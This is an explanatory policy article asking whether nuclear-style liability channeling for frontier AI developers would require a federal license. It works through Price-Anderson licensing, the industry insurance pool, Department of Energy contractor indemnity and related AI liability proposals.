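# Would nuclear-style liability channeling for frontier AI need a federal license?

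## What is liability channeling, and why is it proposed for frontier AI?

Liability channeling is a legal arrangement that puts the cost of an accident on one designated party, even if others were at fault. It comes from nuclear law. The United States adopted a form of it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and two treaties of the 1960s, the Paris and Vienna conventions, set out a stricter form for their member countries. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

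Channeling builds on ordinary ideas from insurance law. Third-party liability is a firm's duty to compensate outsiders whom it harms, such as the neighbors of a plant. An insurer spreads that cost by collecting premiums from many firms and paying, up to a stated limit, for the few that have accidents. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover what another party owes, and in the nuclear scheme the federal government makes that promise. A liability cap is the most that all responsible parties together can be required to pay for one accident. Victims depend on the legislature for compensation above the cap. The US nuclear statute has a special procedure for Congress to approve more money, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), it does not specify where that money would come from.

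### One accident, three defendants

Suppose a valve in a reactor sticks open. The supplier delivered a flawed valve, the reactor's designer put the warning gauge where nobody would look, and the operator's crew misread other instruments. A town has to evacuate, and its residents lose $1 billion.

Under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, the residents can sue all three companies. Each company will blame the other two, and whichever pays first can sue the others for their shares (a right of recourse). Because none can know in advance how a court will divide the bill, each wants insurance for the whole billion, and insurers have to commit that amount three times for a single accident.

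Under legal channeling, only the operator is liable, and the residents need not prove that it did anything wrong. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on that treaty, the residents have no claim against the designer or the supplier, and the operator generally cannot recover from those firms what it has paid out. The two exceptions are that the operator can pursue an individual who meant to cause the damage (but not that person's employer) and can use any right of recourse that a contract expressly grants. According to the agency, the rule is meant to let insurers concentrate their limited capacity on the operator and to avoid long suits and countersuits over who was to blame.

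The American method is economic channeling. The residents may still sue the valve supplier, and a court may still find the supplier liable, but the operator's insurance and indemnity pay. *The Compensation Convention*, an article about a later nuclear liability treaty, describes this as a different legal theory with the same practical result. The difference still kept the United States out of the Paris and Vienna conventions, and the later treaty needed a special clause to let it in. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) records that a single law firm represented all the defendants after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

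Both methods fail if the designated party cannot pay. Suppliers are then left with the judgments against them under economic channeling, while legal channeling leaves victims with nobody else to sue. This is why the Paris Convention also requires the operator to carry insurance or other financial security.

The stricter method grew out of the American one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces it to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, which argued that suppliers should not be liable for a component after delivery because they no longer control it. Critics objected that suppliers who faced no liability would do poor work. The report answered that operators would buy only from firms with the best reputations, which is plausible where a few expert buyers choose among a few well-known sellers, but less so elsewhere. The report also predicted that victims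 would go after suppliers because they had more money than operators. Largely for that reason, India later wrote its law to keep negligent suppliers exposed to liability, since its operators were state companies with far smaller resources.

### Why Congress acted in 1957

Until 1954 the US government or its military ran every nuclear facility in the country. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and operate reactors under federal license, but it left ordinary tort law in place, so an accident could ruin a designer or a parts maker as easily as a utility. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), puts the insurance then available at $60 million, which was too little to ease concerns. Congress added a federal indemnity of $500 million and capped the combined liability of all parties at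 $560 million, the sum of the two. It wanted to ensure that victims could draw on a fund and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private firms away. Brown stresses a fear that connected these aims, that a large accident would bankrupt the responsible company and leave the injured with nothing.

Most of the evidence that firms would have stayed away without a liability cap comes from the firms themselves. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), people living near two planned plants challenged the cap as unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger relied on hearings from 1956 and 1957, where spokesmen for the utilities and the component makers had expressed "a categorical unwillingness to participate" without a limit on their liability. Those witnesses stood to gain from the limit. (Brown, too, wrote for a group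 of energy contractors.) The trial judge nonetheless found a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not finish and run its plants without the Act, and the Supreme Court accepted the finding. Opponents argued that the government would have built reactors itself without the Act, but the Court called this speculation and did not resolve it.

In the same case, the trial judge had held that a cap encourages plant builders and owners to be careless. Burger replied that the cap left the licensing process, with its detailed review of every reactor, as rigorous as before, and that a utility would in any case lose heavily from an accident at its own plant. His first point holds only where a licensing process exists, which matters for AI. The Court decided only that Congress had acted rationally, not that caps do no harm to safety.

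### The case for copying the scheme

The main argument for bringing channeling to AI is that a frontier developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could order. Because the developer can't lose more than it owns, it has too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cause more harm than that. For a hypothetical developer worth $50 billion and a catastrophe costing $500 billion, a precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer. If the precaution costs $1 billion, a developer that follows its financial interest will decline it. Industrial accidents can cause losses on this scale. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima reactor disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage.

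Another argument for channeling is that it would make losses from a shared AI model easier to insure. Insurers can cover house fires because fires in different towns seldom start on the same night. Losses at firms that build on the same AI model are not independent in this way. If several thousand firms run customer accounts, medical records or factory controls on one model, a single flaw could injure the customers of all of them in the same week, and every firm's insurer would receive a claim at once. Channeling would leave the total loss unchanged but gather it in one place, where an insurer can see its size and set a limit. Otherwise, the loss would be spread over thousands of policies, and the insurers that wrote them may not know that they have all covered the same model. Nuclear risk is already separated this way in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that ordinary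 property and liability policies exclude nuclear damage because the special scheme pays for it.

The 1957 Act's other purpose, to encourage an industry that said it would not build without liability protection, applies less well to AI. Frontier developers have built and sold their models without such protection, so the case for channeling in AI has to rest mainly on compensation and deterrence.

### Trout's proposal

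Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers of frontier models liable for what the paper calls Critical AI Occurrences: events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Lawmakers might identify them by the money lost, by the technical kind of failure, by the type of threat (a biological weapon, for instance) or by what was hit, such as critical infrastructure. For these events a developer's liability would have three features:

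- It would be strict. Victims would not have to prove fault, and the developer would give up most defenses, though it could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.
- It would be exclusive, so that nobody else would owe the victims anything. On its face this is the legal channeling of the Paris Convention and not the American kind, although Trout draws on the American precedent.
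- It would be limited by a cap.

Developers would also have to buy insurance, and the cap would make little sense without this requirement. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can pay. A cap set well above the firm's own worth and backed by insurance would therefore give victims more than they could collect now. The premium also turns a remote and uncertain loss into a yearly expense. Trout thinks this is especially useful because of a "winner's curse," in which the developers that pull ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Their premiums would be based on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

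Trout suggests that a cap much above a figure like $200 billion would bring little extra care and would mostly discourage activity. The entire American nuclear scheme could supply far less than that in early 2025. Private policies and the industry pool together came to about $16.3 billion for one accident, of which the private policy on the reactor site provided $500 million. The nuclear regime has worked for modest accidents, and Trout calls it a successful precedent. But no American accident has exhausted even the first layer of private insurance. The largest, Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million, so we don't know how the scheme would perform in a true catastrophe.

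Trout also expects insurers to behave somewhat like regulators. With few past accidents to learn from, they would have to study how models fail, inspect developers and advise them on prevention, as nuclear insurers do with their own engineers. Trout also cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the nuclear industry polices itself. When a utility's two top executives ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the executives were dismissed as a result. The commission licenses nuclear plants, so a warning sent to it carries weight that a private inspector's letter lacks. Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

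The proposal reverses the nuclear pattern in one respect. Nuclear law makes the operator liable and exempts the designer. A frontier developer resembles the designer, while the bank or hospital using the model resembles the operator. Trout would still make the developer liable, on the grounds that it can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that this becomes clearer as models act with less supervision and customers understand them less well than developers do. The Harvard argument about losing control on delivery applies to developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but not to those that run the model on their own computers and so keep control of it after the sale. Exclusive liability would also shield careless hospitals along with careful ones. Developers could perhaps address this as the Paris Convention allows, by writing a right of recourse into their customers'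 contracts.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify developers against disasters too large for any insurer and charge them for it. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. Trout contrasts this with the old nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including developers, who would be paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers have a motive to understate the danger, so Trout suggests, among other remedies, ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Trout concedes that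 the survey method needs more testing, and that a government would be no more able than a company to pay damages for a disaster that threatened human survival.

Trout later joined an AI insurance company, which is worth knowing about an advocate of compulsory insurance.

### What the government would have to do

Price-Anderson coverage comes with a federal license or a federal contract. A license is government permission that is legally required for an activity. The government can attach conditions to a license and can withdraw it. A registry is much less restrictive. It is an official list on which firms must identify themselves or their models, but they don't need anyone's approval to act.

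Channeling does not strictly depend on a license. Under the Paris Convention, the operator is whoever the competent public authority designates or recognizes. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that this is normally the license holder, but a state may name someone else, and the courts must accept its choice. A registry could presumably name the operator, but it could not establish that a firm is able to pay, or provide Burger's answer to the objection that a liability cap makes firms careless. Trout's indemnity plan would let a developer train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey, a condition that comes close to a license, although Trout does not call it one.

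## How does a nuclear license produce liability cover?

Congress created the nuclear license three years before it created the liability scheme. The *Commercial licenses* section of the U.S. Code dates from August 30, 1954, as part of the Atomic Energy Act. In September 1957, the Price-Anderson Act added section 170 to the same statute, attaching insurance and indemnity to a license that every private reactor operator already needed. The indemnity also covers licenses issued from the first day of the 1954 Act.

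Congress therefore never had to decide in 1957 whether to create a license for the sake of a liability scheme. Price-Anderson is strong evidence that such a scheme can be attached to a license, but it does little to show that the scheme needs one. Section 170 also adds conditions to a license without creating one, so a lawmaker who copied it for frontier AI would still lack the license those conditions attach to.

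### The license condition and the policy

Section 170, codified at 42 U.S.C. § 2210, requires reactor licenses and construction permits to carry a condition that the holder "have and maintain financial protection," which means insurance or some other proven ability to pay claims from the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may put the same condition on licenses for nuclear materials, but it has done so for very few.

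The statute requires a company starting up a large reactor (at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity) to carry the most insurance that private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, so the requirement can rise with the market without a new act of Congress. *Response Sheet* (Hanson 2021), a draft report to Congress with the NRC chairman's edits, lists some of the increases: $60 million at first, $160 million in 1979, $300 million in 2003 and $450 million in 2017. According to the American Nuclear Society, the figure rose to $500 million in January 2024.

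The company buys its policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies and the only seller. NRC's July 2025 fact sheet, *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year. The policy covers the whole site, however many reactors it has, and American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime total. Claims from one accident would therefore leave less for the next, unless the insurers restored the limit. A company may instead rely on its own resources if three years of accounts clearly show that it could pay. Hanson's draft records that licensees have always bought insurance.

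The company then sends the commission a copy of the policy and the insurer's certificate that the policy is in force. The rules on this are in *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the commission is satisfied, it writes its approval into the license.

### The indemnity agreement

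The company also signs an indemnity agreement, in which the federal government agrees to cover the licensee's liability up to a stated limit. The original statute, *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), provided that the agreement "shall" be a further condition of any license that requires financial protection. The current text uses "may," but the commission's regulations still require every large-reactor licensee to sign.

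The agreement takes effect with the operating license, or earlier if the company first gets a license to store fuel at the site. Its attachment is a short form with blanks for the licensee's name, the amount of financial protection, the license number, the location and the starting date, so nobody could complete it for an unlicensed plant.

The commission publishes model indemnity agreements. eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* is for companies that buy policies, and eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing proof of financial protection* is for companies that rely on their own resources. The second form defines a "person indemnified" as "the licensee and any other person who may be liable for public liability." Public liability is legal liability for a nuclear accident or a precautionary evacuation, except for claims arising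 from war, workers' compensation claims by employees at the site, and damage to the plant's own property.

The words "any other person" extend one company's cover to everybody. The supplier of a faulty valve is covered without signing the agreement, paying a premium or even having a contract with the operator. Hanson's draft calls this "omnibus" coverage. At Three Mile Island, it protected the plant's owners and operator, as well as the companies that had designed, equipped and maintained the plant.

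Some investors want more protection than this. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes talks over Japanese funding for small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The Japanese side fears that its lenders might become liable for a meltdown. US officials have promised orally that the lenders would not be liable, but by late July nobody had put the promise into legal terms. Under the wording of the model agreement, a lender found liable by a court would be a person indemnified like any other, and the scheme would pay the lender's liability up to the cap. But victims could still sue the lender, because the US uses economic channeling.

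The agreement also changes what victims have to prove after a severe accident. The commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" when a substantial offsite release has caused, or will probably cause, substantial offsite damage. The licensee then gives up the main defenses for itself and everyone else the agreement covers. None of them can argue that they took proper care, that the victim was careless, or that an outside event intervened. They also cannot rely on a filing deadline if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

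Congress introduced these waivers in 1966, when many states still required victims to prove fault. It left state law unchanged and authorized the commission to put the waivers into indemnity agreements and to require them in insurance policies. The license condition leads to a contract that gives victims something close to strict liability. For a smaller accident, defendants can still raise any defense state law allows.

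The agreement stays in force until the plant's last license expires, and normally until the owner has removed all radioactive material from the site. Closed plants therefore stay in the scheme, but the commission has let many of them reduce their insurance and leave the industry pool as they are dismantled.

In 2024, Congress extended the commission's authority to indemnify new licensees from the end of 2025 to December 31, 2065. *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* (Doane, 2021), a staff paper for the commissioners, had recommended only ten more years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as new reactor designs arrived. A plant that gets its construction permit before the deadline qualifies even if its operating license comes later. The basic duty to keep financial protection has no end date.

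### What happens if cover lapses

At least 30 days before a policy ends, the licensee must either tell the commission that it has renewed the policy or file proof of other cover. If the commission finds the cover inadequate, the license does not end automatically, but the commission may suspend or revoke it, or issue a milder order.

If a company fails to pay what it owes to the industry pool after an accident elsewhere, the commission can pay on its behalf, which gives the government a lien (a legal claim) on all the company's property. If the commission finds that the company can afford to repay the money, the company has 120 days to do so. If it doesn't, the commission moves to suspend its license for 30 days and can then go as far as terminating it. The statute also permits agreements in which a licensee consents in advance to automatic revocation.

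The threat of suspending a license is most useful for collecting money from pool members that had no part in the accident. Their reactors are still working, so each day of suspension would cost them revenue. The threat would achieve little against the company that had the accident, since its reactor would probably be shut already.

### The industry pool and the arithmetic

The pool is the second layer of financial protection, and it holds no money in advance. If damages from an accident exceed the site's own insurance, every large-reactor licensee owes a payment called a retrospective premium. Each licensee pays an equal share per reactor, up to a limit, regardless of who caused the accident.

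Suppose an accident causes $2.4 billion of covered damage. The site's policy pays the first $500 million, which leaves $1.9 billion. With 95 reactors in the pool, the owners owe $20 million for each reactor. In a much larger accident every owner reaches the limit, and the total available is the most that the scheme can pay. The Congressional Research Service worked out this total in February 2025:

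| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Industry pool | 95 reactors × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Total before surcharge | | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge if claims exceed that total | 5% of the pool | $0.75 billion |
| Total with surcharge | | $16.26 billion |

The rounded totals are $15.5 billion and $16.3 billion. In August 2026 the regulations still had the same figures for the site policy and the premium. The next inflation adjustment is due by 2028.

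The number of reactors is less certain. According to the NRC, the 95 are 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1 in California, which has closed but still participates. But American Nuclear Insurers describes the pool as open only to operating reactors. With 94 members, the total including the surcharge falls to about $16.1 billion, which is the American Nuclear Society's figure. The number could also rise. *US nuclear restarts* (Thomas, 2026) reports that electricity demand from large technology companies has helped prompt restarts of closed plants. Each additional reactor would add about $158 million before the surcharge, or roughly 1%.

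The size of the fund depends on how many companies pay into it, not on how much damage an accident could do. If half the reactors closed, the fund would shrink by about half, but the remaining reactors would be no less dangerous. Hanson's draft collects plant owners' estimates of off-site economic costs in their most extreme accident scenarios. These range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, so the fund would cover some of the accidents and fall far short in others. A pool of frontier developers would have a more serious problem because there are so few of them. Five developers each paying the nuclear premium would raise only $790 million.

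Victims might also wait years for the money. An owner pays no more than $24.714 million per reactor a year, so a full retrospective premium takes seven annual payments. The limit protects the owners' finances. In a draft, Hanson tested selected companies' 2018 accounts and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above that range, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The present limit is near the bottom of the range, but the test assumes ordinary business conditions. If an accident led regulators to shut similar reactors, the owners would lose income when their premiums were due.

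### Does the government stand behind the private layers?

For large reactors, the federal government no longer covers whatever Price-Anderson's two private layers do not, though the act is commonly described that way. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor licensees against damage awards above the liability limit. That was close to the truth in 1957, when the government added $500 million of indemnity to $60 million of private insurance.

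Section 170 offers the indemnity only where the commission requires less than $560 million of financial protection. The federal indemnity equals $560 million minus the required protection, up to $500 million.

Congress created the pool in 1975, with a retrospective premium of $5 million per reactor. Each new large reactor then added $5 million to the private cover and reduced the federal indemnity by the same amount. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the pool reached $400 million. With the $160 million site policy, private cover totaled $560 million, so the federal share fell to zero. Doane's paper also describes federal indemnity for large operating reactors as effectively eliminated since 1982. Smaller licensees still have it, and Department of Energy contractors have a separate federal indemnity.

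Above the private layers of cover, a large-reactor owner is now protected only by the cap on its liability. The cap protects the owner as much as an indemnity would, but an indemnity would also pay the victims. For damage beyond the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully, but it has not committed any particular sum. It could raise the money through a tax or charge on reactor licensees.

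The government carries some risk within the second layer, but it does not provide a third layer of its own. If owners fail to pay their retrospective premiums, the commission must guarantee or reinsure the payments and then try to recover the money, so the government bears the loss if some owners never pay. If the yearly limit on premiums makes the pool pay claims too slowly, the commission can ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest.

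Owners of large reactors still sign indemnity agreements, because the agreements contain the waivers of defenses and the guarantee of unpaid premiums. Their fees are low because little indemnity is left. Under eCFR's *General Provisions*, the fee for a reactor with the full $500 million of indemnity is $30 a year per megawatt of thermal capacity, or $90,000 for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. For a large reactor with no remaining indemnity, the minimum fee is $100, or $1,000 if the owner uses a certified financial statement to guarantee its retrospective premium.

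### What the license does for the scheme

Private insurers and reactor owners now provide nearly all the money for large reactors. The license makes five other contributions:

- It names the payer, so victims and insurers know before any accident whose policy will respond.
- It fixes the site and the activity. The agreement covers radioactive material at one stated location, or on its way there or back. An insurer can therefore see what it is covering, and there is less room for argument over which policy applies.
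- It gives the government the power to stop operation. A fine would be one more debt for a company that already can't pay, but a suspended license shuts the plant.
- It opens the plant to inspection. The commission began a special inspection of the Hope Creek plant in March 2026, according to NRC's *News Releases* (2026). Chief Justice Burger's defense of the cap relied on this kind of supervision, which may be about to change. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reports that a presidential order of May 2025 gave the commission 18 months to overhaul its rules.
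- It supplies the pool's members. Every company with a license for a large reactor has to join, so the owner of a well-run plant cannot leave to avoid paying for a badly run one. The license also gives the commission a complete list of who owes money after an accident.

Because cover depends on the license, a new kind of license needs a matching change in the liability rules. In March 2026, for example, the commission amended its financial protection rules to include reactors licensed under Part 53, an additional set of licensing regulations.

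## How does a Department of Energy contract give the same cover without a license?

The Department of Energy hires companies, universities and other nonprofits to run most of its laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites. Most of this work needs no reactor license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so there is usually no license to which an insurance requirement could be attached. Section 170(d) of the Atomic Energy Act attaches the cover to the contract instead, saying that the Secretary of Energy "shall" sign an indemnity agreement with anyone whose work under a department contract involves a risk of public liability.

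### The standard clause

The agreement is a clause in the federal procurement rules, *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2024), 48 CFR 952.250-70. The main contract for running Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, includes it. Contractors must copy the clause into any subcontract that may carry a nuclear risk, unless the subcontractor already has the commission's cover for that work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the statute protects a contractor even if someone forgets to include the clause.

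The cover extends to anyone who may be liable, as it does under a license. The department's report includes an example from the Senate's 1957 consideration of the bill: if an airline neglected an engine and its plane crashed into a reactor, the indemnity would protect the airline. The indemnity applies even when gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the accident. After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the contractor also gives up much the same defenses as a licensee.

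In 2005, Congress set the limit for an accident in the United States at $10 billion, to be adjusted for inflation every five years. The 2018 adjustment raised it to $13.7 billion. According to the American Nuclear Society, the 2023 adjustment raised it to $16.6 billion, slightly more than the fund for a large licensed reactor.

The cover has been mandatory only since 1988. Before then, the department routinely granted the indemnity only after an official found that the work could cause at least $60 million of damage. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) describes this finding as politically awkward, because the department had to state publicly that its own project was dangerous. New Mexico ran into the problem in the early 1980s, when the department said it currently intended to indemnify the operator of a planned nuclear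 waste site but could not give up its discretion. An AI scheme that made cover depend on an agency's finding of danger would give the agency the same reason to hesitate.

### Who pays

The contractor normally buys no insurance and joins no industry pool, so taxpayers pay from the first dollar. Under the clause, the department reimburses the contractor for nuclear liability insurance only if the department has approved or ordered the policy. The department can promise the full amount of the indemnity before Congress has appropriated any money, which federal agencies ordinarily may not do. Like an insurer, the department can require its approval before anyone pays a claim, and it can take over the defense of a lawsuit.

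One reason for this arrangement is that nobody sells the insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers commercial reactors, told the contractors' group that it had "routinely declined" to insure department contractors. It cited lawsuits over troubled operations and contamination at the sites, some of it still unknown. In 1998 it had estimated that any policy would cover at most $200 million and cost between $500,000 and $2 million a year. Insuring 60 main contractors would therefore have cost $30 million to $120 million a year, for about 2% of the cover the government was already providing.

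The contractors' group argues from these figures that the indemnity is a bargain. Over 28 years the premiums would have come to between $840 million and $3.36 billion, while the government paid about $453 million in two large settlements, over a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, and the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. The comparison leaves out a $20 million government settlement with Fernald workers and visitors, and a 2019 radioactive leak at the University of Washington that cost about $150 million, including cleanup and rebuilding. Adding both brings the total to about $623 million, still below the lowest premium estimate. But the indemnity exists mainly for an accident costing billions, and we can't infer a fair premium from 28 years without one.

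### What disciplines the contractor

Contractors have no license to lose and pay no premium, so the Department of Energy relies on rules and penalties to keep them careful. It has rules on nuclear safety and radiation protection, and it writes further safety orders into individual contracts. It can impose civil penalties for violations on the contractor and on any subcontractor or supplier that the indemnity protects. Directors, officers and employees face criminal penalties if they knowingly and willfully break a nuclear safety rule and the violation causes a nuclear accident, or would have caused one if undetected.

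The rules are more lenient for nonprofits, which run several of the laboratories. Until 2005, seven named organizations were exempt from civil penalties, and the department automatically waived penalties for nonprofit educational institutions. Congress replaced these exceptions with a cap that limits a nonprofit's penalties to the fees it receives under the contract in a year. A university that runs a laboratory for a small fee can therefore be fined only a small amount, even for a serious violation.

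The contract gives the department more leverage than the fines do. It can cut a contractor's fee, decline to renew the contract, terminate it, or bar the company from future federal work. For a firm that depends on government contracts, exclusion could cost more than any civil penalty. Termination also works well at a government-owned site because the department can keep the facility and bring in another operator.

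This discipline depends on the department policing work it ordered. Its enforcement office is separate from the offices that run the projects, and the department describes it as a counterweight to their budgets and deadlines. The department also calls the arrangement "self-regulatory." A commercial reactor owner answers to a commission that isn't its customer. However, the department must pay for an accident it fails to prevent, which gives it an incentive the commission lacks.

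The contractors say there is no evidence that indemnity has made anyone careless. In 1988 and 2005 they defeated proposals to hold contractors responsible for their worst conduct, such as gross negligence, and they warn that companies would stop working for the department if Congress added such an exception to the indemnity. But the insurers' refusal to cover the sites is hard to reconcile with a clean safety record, even if much of the contamination dates from before the 1988 penalties.

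### The department's recommendation to keep the cover

In January 2023 the department recommended that Congress continue the indemnity and keep it broad and mandatory. It had received comments from eleven organizations and individuals, most from the nuclear industry or businesses connected with it. Contractors said they might stop taking nuclear work without the indemnity, and the department agreed that losing them would put its missions at risk. These warnings, like the utilities' testimony in 1957, came from firms that benefit from the protection. The contractors' warnings are more plausible than the utilities' were, because the contractors have no private insurance to fall back on.

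Critics called the indemnity a subsidy that hides the true cost of nuclear energy and puts cleaner sources at a disadvantage. They also cited Fukushima as proof that the limit was too low. The department replied to the subsidy complaint that it already reimburses its contractors' costs. If contractors could buy insurance, the department would pay the premiums and might also have to pay some of the damages. It responded to the complaint about the limit by citing the procedure for asking Congress for more money, which doesn't rebut the claim that the limit is too low.

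The department's reply on subsidy makes sense when the government is the only customer, because the government owns the weapons plant, wants the product and would bear the cost either way. But when a company sells to the public, its customers would normally pay for its insurance through the price, so the government would be subsidizing the product if it covered the company for free.

The department also asked Congress to raise the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, and the 2024 version of the clause has the higher figure.

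### Reactors in the pilot program

The department's recent reactor program is closer to an AI developer's situation, because the companies are building products they hope to sell. In May 2025, the president ordered the department to authorize test reactors outside its national laboratories, aiming for three to reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Terrestrial Energy, Oklo execute DOE agreements*. Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Aalo Atomics met the deadline. Valar's reactor in Utah was the first the department had authorized to be built and run entirely outside a national laboratory, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Valar’s Ward 250 achieves criticality*.

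These reactors operate without a commission license. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE’s office of Nuclear Energy issues request for application* (2025), a law firm's summary of the program, the commission has jurisdiction over department reactors that demonstrate commercial suitability, but the presidential order classes these designs as research. The reactors must still be under contract with the department, so each company signs an "other transaction agreement," a flexible contract outside the usual procurement rules. The company finds the site and pays for everything from fuel to decommissioning.

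Neither Hogan Lovells' summary nor the public guidance for the follow-on program, the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*, covers indemnity. The best guide is the department's 2023 report, which predates the program. When it was written, the department had never signed such an agreement for work with a nuclear liability risk. The department said it would include the indemnity clause if the agreement was used instead of a procurement contract. If the agreement was used instead of a grant or similar funding, the decision would depend on the facts, mainly whether the department benefited directly from the work, but also how closely it controlled the activity and whether the work took place at one of its sites.

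The department's role favors cover for the pilot reactors, because it authorizes them and has a presidential order to get them built. It also closely supervises the program's fuel makers. Nuclear News' *Standard Nuclear executes OTA with DOE* (2025) reports that one company's agreement moves key parts of its operations to "full DOE oversight." The companies' role weighs against cover, because they pay the costs, own the designs and expect to profit from them. Antares alone has raised $470 million in its latest funding round, according to Axios' *Nuclear test program winners raising major funds* (2026). On balance, the department probably does indemnify these reactors, but that is an inference from its earlier policy, not a known term of the agreements.

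If so, the contract is far more generous than a license would be. Valar's reactor produces about 250 kilowatts of heat. With a license, a reactor that small would have at most $560 million of cover. Under a department contract, the limit would be $16.6 billion, about 30 times as much, and the company would pay no premium. But the arrangement is meant to be temporary, because the administration wants successful designs to move quickly to commission licensing. A company that sells reactors commercially would therefore end up under the license scheme. An AI developer that moved from government work to public sales would have no equivalent scheme to join.

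### Indemnity for other dangerous work

Section 170(d) cannot cover AI harm in general, because it is limited to nuclear risks. It could protect an AI developer in one narrow case, where a department laboratory used the developer's model to run a reactor and the model's error caused a release of radiation. The developer would then be one of the "other persons" who may be liable, and the department would pay.

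A broader power comes from Public Law 85-804, which lets the President and certain agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks." Since the hazard need not be nuclear, an agency could in principle use this law for a contract with an AI developer. The Department of Energy uses it mainly for work abroad that the nuclear indemnity does not reach. The conditions are stricter than those of section 170(d):

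- The work must facilitate the national defense.
- The indemnity applies only to specific projects or programs.
- The head of the agency, or a delegate, must approve it. A developer with a defense contract therefore does not have this cover automatically.

The department says that the law also excludes from cover any liability arising from a contractor's gross negligence or willful misconduct. The clause it quotes is narrower. If the contractor's top officials act in bad faith or with willful misconduct, the clause removes cover for the government's own claims and for damage to the contractor's own property, but not for claims by outsiders.

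Even so, the department considers the law a poor substitute for Price-Anderson. It does not guarantee cover for subcontractors and suppliers, so victims could still find that the liable company cannot pay. It also lacks Price-Anderson's procedures for bringing claims into one court and speeding up payment. An agency that used the law for AI would indemnify a developer without creating a channeling scheme.

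Some bills in Congress would have the Department of Energy test frontier models. A compulsory test is not work that a developer does for the department, so it would not give the developer the cover that a contract does.

### A model with a government version and a public version

Suppose an agency hires a developer to build a model that finds weaknesses in power grid control systems. The developer also sells a version to the public. A criminal gets around the public version's safeguards and uses it to black out a region, and hospitals and factories sue the developer for $3 billion.

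The nuclear indemnity would pay nothing, because there was no nuclear accident. An indemnity for the grid project under Public Law 85-804 would probably not help either, even if the agency had approved one, because it would cover the defense work and not the developer's own sales of the model to the public.

If Congress had passed an AI version of section 170(d), it would cover liability "arising out of or in connection with the contractual activity." The outcome would depend on how broadly those words are read, and the U.S. Department of Energy reads them narrowly. If the department sells radioactive material, its indemnity does not cover the buyer's later commercial activities unless the sales contract requires the buyer to do something for the department. The indemnity would cover a later accident that resulted from the earlier government work, such as one caused by defective packaging.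 By analogy, the grid developer would have to show that the blackout resulted from its work for the agency, not from how it released or guarded the public version.

A recent court case gives the developer a better argument. In the 1960s the government sold radioactive residues that the company Mallinckrodt had produced under a government contract. The first buyer soon failed, and Cotter Corporation bought much of the material from that buyer's lender in 1967. More than 500 people in the St. Louis area later sued Mallinckrodt, Cotter and others over contamination. Cotter settled and asked the government for about $15 million under the indemnity in Mallinckrodt's contract, although Cotter had never been a party to that contract.

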